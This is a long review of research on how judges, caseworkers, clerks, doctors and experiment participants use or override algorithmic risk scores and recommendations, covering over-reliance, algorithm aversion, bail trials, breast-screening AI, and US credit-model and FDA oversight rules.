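Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. These figures fit that idea, though nobody tested it directly. People who are right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake do only slightly better than chance, so their disagreement with the AI is hardly evidence that it is wrong.

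The averages reflect the experiments researchers chose to run. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their small average gain could be due to chance.

### Predicting who will miss court or commit a crime

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website offering small paid jobs, to predict the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial and by loan applicants, as officials and lenders do. For the defendant task, they trained a model on 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. About 30% of them had missed a court date or been arrested again. The model used five facts, including age and previous arrests, but not race or gender.

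Green and Chen set three standards. People should predict more accurately with the score than without it. They should know how accurate their own predictions and the score are, and rely on the score accordingly. They should also respond to the score in the same way regardless of the defendant's race or gender.

The researchers tried several ways of presenting the score. Nearly all made predictions more accurate, but none met the other two standards. Participants couldn't judge how accurate they or the model had been, and they didn't rely on the score more when it was more accurate. People who can't judge a model's accuracy can't reliably override its wrong recommendations twice as often as its right ones.

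Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the score, although the model left race out. An auditor who examined only the model would miss this bias. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had already found the same bias in an earlier pretrial experiment. When the defendant was black, participants were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did, and 21.5% less likely to predict a lower one.

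In other experiments people have largely ignored the machine. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi showed online participants descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a program's prediction, were told that the program was correct for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

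The advice shifted participants' predictions only slightly, mostly towards no new crime, which was the program's less reliable prediction. The figures that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give for the 50 cases imply that the program was wrong about nine of the 32 defendants it predicted would not reoffend and three of the 18 it predicted would.

In a second study, the researchers told participants after every case what the defendant had done. This didn't make them more likely to follow the program's advice, even when its first predictions were mostly correct. In a third, they paid participants for accurate answers, which didn't make them more likely to follow the advice either. Paying them to agree with the program did, so they were able to follow it when they had a reason to.

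The participants may have lost little accuracy by sticking to their own predictions. Dressel and Farid had earlier found no significant difference in accuracy between groups of laypeople and the COMPAS risk tool. When two predictors are about equally accurate, each is right in about half of the cases where they disagree, so switching from one to the other doesn't improve accuracy on average.

### Monitors who left the worst errors alone

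An operator might not need staff to improve every decision if staff reliably stopped the very bad ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants predicted American high school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background.

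Participants could take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose recommendations that were almost identical, and told participants that both sources missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

People who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they weren't just approving them. They were also more confident in their final predictions than people who couldn't make changes, but their predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the other group.

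Sele and Chugunova then looked separately at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. Their changes to the worst recommendations averaged 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others. These differences are small, but a safeguard against serious mistakes should change the worst recommendations more often and by more.

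It isn't clear that anyone could have done much better, because the participants saw the same nine facts as the model. A student whose result was far from the prediction was probably unusual in some way that the profile didn't mention, such as being ill on the day of the test. The experiment is a good test of a monitor who has only the model's information, but a weaker test of an official who can interview the applicant. An agency that shows its staff only the model's information should expect similar results.

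### Why people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes prefer them

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. People who hadn't seen it perform were indifferent or preferred it.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to prefer advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person. In one experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore, 88% of participants chose the algorithm. In the Zurich experiment, participants chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time even when they couldn't change the result.

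These findings conflict less than they seem to. People tend to give their own judgement more weight than anyone's advice, so they are less likely to favour an algorithm over their own judgement than over a stranger's. They are also less likely to favour it once they have seen it fail. Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations makes them more willing to use it. In Zurich this raised the share who chose the model by seven percentage points, but the adjustments made the predictions worse.

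Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a recommendation that is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which wrong warnings from a computer system increased drug-prescribing errors by 56.9%. Someone can over-rely on a machine without agreeing with it completely. In Zurich, participants changed the model's recommendations as often as the other person's, but by smaller amounts.

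In the loan example, aversion raises both a and b, because the officer overrides more recommendations, right and wrong alike. Over-reliance lowers both. If the lender just tells her to be more sceptical, she will correct more mistakes but also spoil more good recommendations, and the total improves only if a rises by more than twice as much as b. She needs help telling the wrong recommendations from the good ones.

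### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In the meta-analysis, experiments that gave people explanations did not have significantly better results than those that didn't. Showing how confident the AI was made no significant difference either. An explanation can still give someone a good reason to override a recommendation, as when an officer sees that a refusal depends on an address she knows to be wrong.

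A model simple enough to read may not solve the problem. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, describes an experiment in which they and their collaborators asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how much weight it gave each fact, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone received the same information about the apartments and the same predictions.

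People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no better at following it when it was right. People who could see a model's weights were also less likely to notice and correct a large mistake, probably because they had too much information to take in. Rudin's case for readable models still holds for an applicant who wants to know the rule or an auditor with time to study it, but a reviewer with a queue of cases may get less from such a model.

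In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think researchers gave explanations an unfair test. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten papers included any experiments that gave this feedback.

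This turned out to matter for explanations:

| What participants received | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback on the right answer | g = 0.30 |
| Explanations without feedback | g = −0.31 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found something similar when they told participants how each case had turned out. A plausible reason is that people have to see many explanations alongside the right answers before they can recognise the ones that accompany a mistake.

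The evidence for this is still limited. The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with otherwise identical people who didn't, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors in the meta-analysis one at a time and found that the effect kept the same direction, but they agree that only new experiments can settle the question.

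Even if they are right, many operators would struggle to provide this feedback. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, but those loans exclude the applicants it refused.

Training might instead focus on the machine's known weaknesses. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and the system. Participants controlled a changing process rather than judging cases, so lenders and agencies would need to test the idea on their own decisions.

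### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An operator could also require staff to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts the habit of accepting the first available answer. It should also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees.

Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also rated each case, and its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before they gave their own, and half gave their own first.

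In the third case, 66.2% of those who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. After the first group saw the rating and could reconsider, only 43.2% of them gave the correct answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen it from the start.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, but well over half gave a wrong answer, because many settled on "medium". An agency that counted only how often its staff agreed with the machine would have missed most of the machine's influence.

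Seeing the AI's rating first helped people when the rating was right. In the first two cases, 63.2% of the people who had already seen it judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who hadn't. An agency that hid the recommendation to protect its staff from bad advice would also deprive them of good advice.

In other experiments, people did better when they made their own judgement first. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, those who answered before seeing it did better than those who saw it first, though both groups still over-relied on the AI to some extent. In one of Green and Chen's pretrial experiments, people were most accurate when they estimated the risk themselves, saw the score and then revised their estimate.

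An early judgement also helps with oversight, even if it doesn't improve decisions. If the operator keeps both the officer's first answer and her final one, an overseer can see how often the machine's recommendation changed her answer and whether the changes were improvements.

### The first recommendation and the thousandth

Most of these experiments last an hour or less, but a caseworker may use the same tool for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it.

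People may stop checking a tool that is usually right, or start ignoring one that raises too many alarms, which hospitals call alert fatigue. They may also gradually learn when a tool is reliable. If a tool makes a mistake early on, people may continue to distrust it after its accuracy recovers.

Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that a short trial runs together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caseworker decides 100 claims in each of these situations:

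| Situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| She has never used the tool | 70 |
| She uses it for the first time | 78 |
| She has used it for a year | 74 |
| She has used it for a year, and it is then unavailable | 66 |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8. The habituation effect is a loss of 4, perhaps because she now checks less carefully. The tool's overall effect after a year is the sum of these, a gain of 4. What Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, shown in the last row, is a loss of 4 when she works without the tool, compared with how she would do if she had never had it.

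In many trials, each person has the tool for a random selection of their cases and works without it on the rest. If using the tool for some of her cases changed her habits as much as using it for all of them, such a trial would show a gain of 8 after a year, with a score of 74 with the tool and 66 without it. That is twice the real benefit, because her own skills have declined during the year.

Wang and Baiocchi would instead assign each person to a schedule. Some people would have the tool always or never, and others would start or stop using it at different times. This design needs more participants, but it can show whether a caseworker is getting better at judging the machine or losing the ability to work without it.

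Their framework covers tools that give a single recommendation and stay the same during the trial. Many language models meet neither condition, although researchers have begun to test them as assistants for medical diagnosis. A chatbot can give arguments for its answer when a doctor questions it, which may make a wrong recommendation harder to reject. Experiments with a fixed risk score can't show how often that happens.

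### What online participants can tell us about professionals

Most of the people in the bail experiments had never decided a bail case. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople because real judges differ in their experience, local rules and whether they already use such a tool, and any of these differences could distort a comparison. Randomly assigning laypeople let the researchers be fairly sure that the advice caused the difference they measured.

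That makes the results good evidence about how advice affects people in general, but not about how often a judge follows it. In the meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference to the results. Agudo and colleagues also cite work by Green and Chen suggesting that laypeople and professionals behave alike in such tasks, but Sele and Chugunova point to earlier evidence that experts rely on algorithms less than laypeople do. Experts might therefore correct more of a machine's mistakes, or reject more of its good advice.

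Professionals also know things that experiments usually leave out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, distinguishes the recorded facts that a risk tool uses from those that only the judge can observe, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. These observations may give a judge good grounds for overriding a score. She may also respond to a defendant's manner or her own tiredness, which reveal little or nothing about the risk. An experiment that gives participants the same short description that the program used removes the best reasons for an override, along with some of the worst.

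## What do judges, doctors and caseworkers do with machine recommendations at work?

Studies of professionals at work can test whether they make good use of facts that a program lacks. But researchers studying a courtroom don't know the right answer for every case, as they do in a laboratory.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a judge decides 100 bail cases. She releases 70 defendants, and 14 of them miss a court date or get arrested again. She detains the other 30, so nobody finds out how many of them would have done the same. If a risk tool would have released ten of those 30, a researcher can't tell how many of those ten releases would have been mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this as the selective labels problem. A lender has the same problem with the applicants it refuses.

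The researcher could assume that the ten detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal record. This assumption fails if the judge detained them for a reason missing from the data, for instance because they had told an officer they planned to leave the state.

A better method uses differences between judges. In many courts a case goes to whoever is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases some people whom the strict one would have detained, and how those people behave after release is evidence about the people the strict judge detained. The method provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

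Officials may also care about more than the outcome the tool predicts. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison for a serious crime may agree that the offender is unlikely to reoffend but think he deserves prison anyway. Researchers therefore like to study bail, where the law in several of the places they have studied tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime.

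### A simulation of better bail decisions

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the best-known estimate of what courts could gain from machine predictions. They trained a model on past bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. In the most favourable simulations, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that "crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court.

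The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people facing a serious one. Stricter judges detained extra people from across the risk range instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

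Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The model reproduces what judges usually do with a given set of recorded facts, and leaves out whatever makes their decisions vary when those facts are the same. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges were responding to noise as if it were useful information.

These figures describe what might happen if the model made the decisions, so they don't show what judges would do with its advice. A judge can ignore a recommendation, and she may do so in exactly the cases where her own judgement is poor.

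### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has since 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail. The legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson reported in 2018 that releases had risen only slightly and that the increase faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests did not fall.

Albright used a natural experiment in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article about this research, stresses that judges changed their decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. So the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that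 it protected them, because a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

Albright's result is compatible with Stevenson's, because a large effect on marginal cases can be small when averaged over all cases, and a defendant who gets easier bail terms might have gone free anyway.

A paper by Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to replace the recommended terms with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants (cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*).

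Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But judges used the scores less over time, and the state didn't get the gain in public safety that the tool's designers had expected.

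One reason is that judges were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, but many people also regard it as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides a 19-year-old's score may fully accept the prediction, so it would be wrong to count her decision as a failure to use the tool. Mercy can't explain every departure from the advice, though, since departures also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

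Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter, and reoffending was slightly higher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this simulation tentative. It assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which the selective labels problem gives us reason to doubt.

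### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. In a randomly selected half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and nine facts about their criminal history. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit, and cash bail.

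The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

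In this trial, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when she saw it and 69.9% when she didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. It also left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged, at about 25% of cases in each group, although the tool recommended cash bail in about 36%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in this trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time, which is misleading because the judge's decisions often matched recommendations she hadn't seen.

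Randomisation makes it possible to measure a change in errors even though nobody knows how the people on cash bail would have behaved without it. Imagine a simpler court that either releases or detains people, with 100 defendants in each group. These numbers are invented:

| | Released and behaved | Released and misbehaved | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| With the tool | 63 | 12 | 25 |

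Let N be the unknown number of people in each group who would behave if released. People were assigned to the groups at random, so N should be about the same in both. Without the tool, the judge wrongly detained N − 60 people and wrongly released 15. With it, she wrongly detained N − 63 and wrongly released 12. She made six fewer mistakes with the tool, whatever N is.

The researchers found no significant difference in Dane County, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found none when they looked separately at men and women, or at white and non-white defendants. The judge also didn't reliably choose the right recommendations to override.

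An average effect can be close to zero because larger effects cancel out. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a study in which judges read invented cases with or without a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of prison from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. The Wisconsin researchers did not report results by income.

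The same judge decided some cases with the tool and others without it, so the trial could also miss lasting changes in her habits, the problem Wang and Baiocchi raise.

For missed court dates and violent crime, following the tool automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, because its recommendations depend on a cut-off that officials choose as well as on its scores. This finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the apparently opposite result from Kleinberg and colleagues.

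### Which judges override well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) deals with the cut-off problem by comparing each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, it estimates how many of the released people would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge therefore does better or worse than the tool only if she ranks defendants differently, not because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To estimate how the people she detained would have behaved, the paper uses the decisions of more lenient judges who drew similar cases.

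The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. On average, these overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the usual rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

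The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. They resembled the other judges in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information that the tool ignored. Most of this information came from a written report rather than the defendant's manner. Judges in this city usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the facts behind the score and others that the score left out, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address, and any warning from a pretrial officer that he might be dangerous. Better judges gave weight to such warnings, while weaker ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state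 address, which predicted little. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

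Figures for individual judges are too imprecise for courts to let only the best judges override the tool. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of judges beat the tool, but they cannot reliably identify which judges those are. They suggest teaching judges which extra facts to consider. This seems more practical, although nobody has shown that it works.

These results also depend on the law. Judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a higher misconduct rate at the same release rate counts as worse performance. That standard would not work for Virginia's sentencing judges.

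### Caseworkers who caught wrong scores

Child welfare offers the most encouraging evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the result, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

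The workers didn't know about the fault. They had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records, which must often have conflicted with the score. The participants in the Zurich experiment, by contrast, saw only the facts that the model had used.

The fault affected particular inputs, so a worker with the correct records could notice that something was wrong. A bias built into the model would be much harder to notice, because it affects every score and leaves nothing to compare it with. Still, another study of the same agency found that workers' decisions reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated to 9%, from the 20% that the tool alone would have produced. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers investigated the right families.

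### Clerks who almost never objected

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons they gave included lack of time, fear of trouble with their supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had set out the profiling rules.

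A low override rate alone doesn't prove over-reliance, because clerks should leave correct profiles unchanged. But these profiles summarised a person's prospects from a short list of questions, and it is hard to believe that more than 99% of them needed no correction. The reasons the clerks gave also have little to do with whether the profiles were right.

### An admissions score that hardly mattered

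Lee and colleagues tested whether a different score changes the decision about the same applicant at a selective American university. They trained two models with the same method on data from different past years, and the two predicted admission about equally well. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two models' scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

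This approach neatly avoids the ethical problem of deliberately giving applicants bad scores, because neither model was known to be worse.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention.

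The experiment could have missed an important effect. It rules out effects larger than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a lucky score could still have raised someone's chances by a quarter. The typical difference in scores was also small, about two steps on the scale. The experiment can't show whether officers ignored the score or used it sensibly while discounting small differences.

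### Radiologists and pathologists

Doctors often look at the same evidence as the software. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions didn't make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists gave the program too little weight compared with their own reading, and wrongly treated its prediction as an independent second opinion although both rested on the same image. They concluded that it would usually be better to assign each case either to a doctor or to the program, rather than to both.

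The participants in this experiment were specialists doing a familiar task, though not in ordinary hospital work. Expertise alone is evidently not enough to know how much weight to give a machine's recommendations.

Pathologists in another study did rely on the machine too much. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a program that helped them tell types of liver cancer apart. They became more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Although it was usually right, it didn't make every pathologist more accurate.

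The strongest field evidence in favour of machine assistance comes from breast cancer screening. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software estimated the cancer risk from each image and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the high-risk images and one read the rest.

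Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't automatically a benefit, because screening can detect tumours that would never have caused harm. The more important measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. In results published in January 2026, it was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to establish that the AI method was no worse.

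Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, also partly solve the selective labels problem. If a radiologist wrongly clears a woman, her cancer is usually found later. When a judge detains a defendant, no follow-up can show how he would have behaved if released.

MASAI doesn't show that radiologists are good at correcting the software. Its main innovation was to use the software to set how much human attention each image received. A judge at a bail hearing, by contrast, gets the same kind of advice in every case and has to work out for herself when it is wrong. MASAI also tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't separate the effect of the risk estimates from that of the marks on the images.

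### Why some officials override and others comply

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools, citing frequent overrides and the fading influence of Virginia's tool. This is good evidence that judges don't simply obey the tools. But a judge who often overrides a tool can still over-rely on it, if she accepts its bad recommendations and rejects its good ones. Albright's finding also shows that a recommendation can sway judges without giving them new information.

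Workload, the usual explanation for compliance, doesn't fully explain it. Polish clerks said they lacked time, but bail judges also decide in minutes and still reject more than half of the recommendations to detain. Overriding a recommendation may take clerks more effort than it takes judges. A judge has to make a decision anyway, and either choice takes her the same time, but a clerk who changes a profile has more work to do than if she had left it alone, and perhaps an argument with her supervisor. Such obstacles don't always lead to compliance, since the Allegheny workers resisted wrong scores even when they needed approval.

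Accountability can make people follow a machine's recommendations more often without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. These judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before an election, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A judge who releases someone against advice may end up in the newspapers if that person commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a detained person would have been harmless. Voters see only the mistaken releases, so their scrutiny makes judges more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

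The tool's accuracy matters too. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve. If one defendant who would misbehave and one who wouldn't are chosen at random, a tool with a value of 0.7 gives the first a higher score 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Judges are right to think that such a tool makes many mistakes, but most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city weren't good at finding them.

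The remaining explanation, private information, probably explains the most. The hotline workers and the best bail judges had relevant facts that were not in the tool, and they corrected some of its mistakes. The weaker judges had the same reports as the best ones but used them badly.

No study has varied workload, accountability, tool quality and private information separately across these professions, and the tools differ as much as the jobs do. Polish clerks might have changed many more profiles if they had a bail judge's independence, but nobody knows whether they would have changed the profiles that were wrong.

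## How is oversight designed for credit, medicine and hiring?

A caseworker can correct only the decisions she reviews. If a model is wrong about a whole group of people, somebody has to examine the model itself. In the United States, bank supervisors, the medical device regulator and New York City each arrange this differently, and none relies on publishing source code.

### Credit: checking the bank's own checks

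American bank supervisors expect each bank to examine its own credit models, and government examiners then judge how well the bank manages the risk. The supervisors don't approve models in advance. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on this work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed.

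For a new credit model, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Before the bank first uses the model, validators examine its design, including the choice of data and the assumptions behind it. They may also compare it with other models.
2. They compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 40 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and there were 70, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it.
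3. Staff keep monitoring the model, because customers and the economy change.
4. The bank lists the model in an inventory, which helps it notice, for instance, that several models depend on the same doubtful data.

Under the guidance, a bank should learn how a vendor's model works and track its results even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

The second step can reveal that a model is too lenient, but it leaves out the people the bank refused. It therefore catches mistakes that lose the bank money more easily than mistakes that wrongly deny applicants a loan. This fits the purpose of the guidance, which defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Turning away good customers does lose the bank some profit, but the guidance was not written to protect those customers.

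The new guidance is also looser than the old. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes hand-written rules and generative AI. The 2011 version called for a review of each model at least once a year, but banks now set the timing themselves. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models among the documents the agencies withdrew.

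Because bank examinations are confidential, outsiders can't count how often examiners have made a bank fix a credit model, so they can't tell whether the examinations leave applicants better off.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A separate legal doctrine, disparate impact, addresses harm to applicants. Under it, a lender's neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended that. The lender can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but can still lose if another rule would meet the same need with less harm.

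Developers can answer that last question in practice for learned models, because they can produce many alternatives with little effort. A lender first estimates applicants' race, usually from surnames and addresses, because federal law mostly forbids it to ask about race outside mortgage lending. It then compares approval rates between groups. Finally, it retrains the model many times, leaving out a fact about applicants or penalising large gaps between groups, and looks for a version that predicts about as well with a smaller gap.

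The lender that refused recent movers could easily find an alternative, since dropping the address rule would close the gap without raising the default rate. Usually the lender has to accept some drawback, such as more defaults. Suppose an alternative model raises one group's approval rate from 70% to 80% of the other's, but also raises the default rate from 5.0% to 5.2%, which is 20 more defaults on 10,000 loans. No statute specifies whether that alternative is good enough.

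Upstart, an online lender, let an outside monitor test its model between 2020 and 2024. The monitor found alternatives with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but it and Upstart couldn't agree on whether the loss of accuracy was small enough to require a change.

In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had built alternative models and had told some lenders to search for less discriminatory ones. The bureau has since reversed its position. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule published in April 2026 removed the disparate impact test from the regulation on equal credit opportunity, effective 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a consumer group's critical account, notes that the test dated from 1977. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau had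 already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Lenders can't ignore the doctrine altogether. It still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and to other loans under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the credit statute. But a firm that makes car loans in a state without such a law now has much less legal reason to look for a better model. A lender could adopt something like the address rule without thinking about race at all, so evidence of intent is unlikely to turn up.

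### Medicine: permission before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. The harm feared is an injury to a patient, for example when a program misses a bleed on a brain scan. The maker of such software usually needs the agency's permission to sell it, and the evidence required depends on the route:

- Most makers show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market.
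- If a product of low or moderate risk has no such predecessor, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category for it.
- For the riskiest devices, the maker has to show directly that the product is safe and effective.

FDA reviewers work mainly from the maker's documents and test results, not from the source code. If the evidence is inadequate, the maker can't lawfully sell the product, which is a far stronger sanction than any in the bank guidance.

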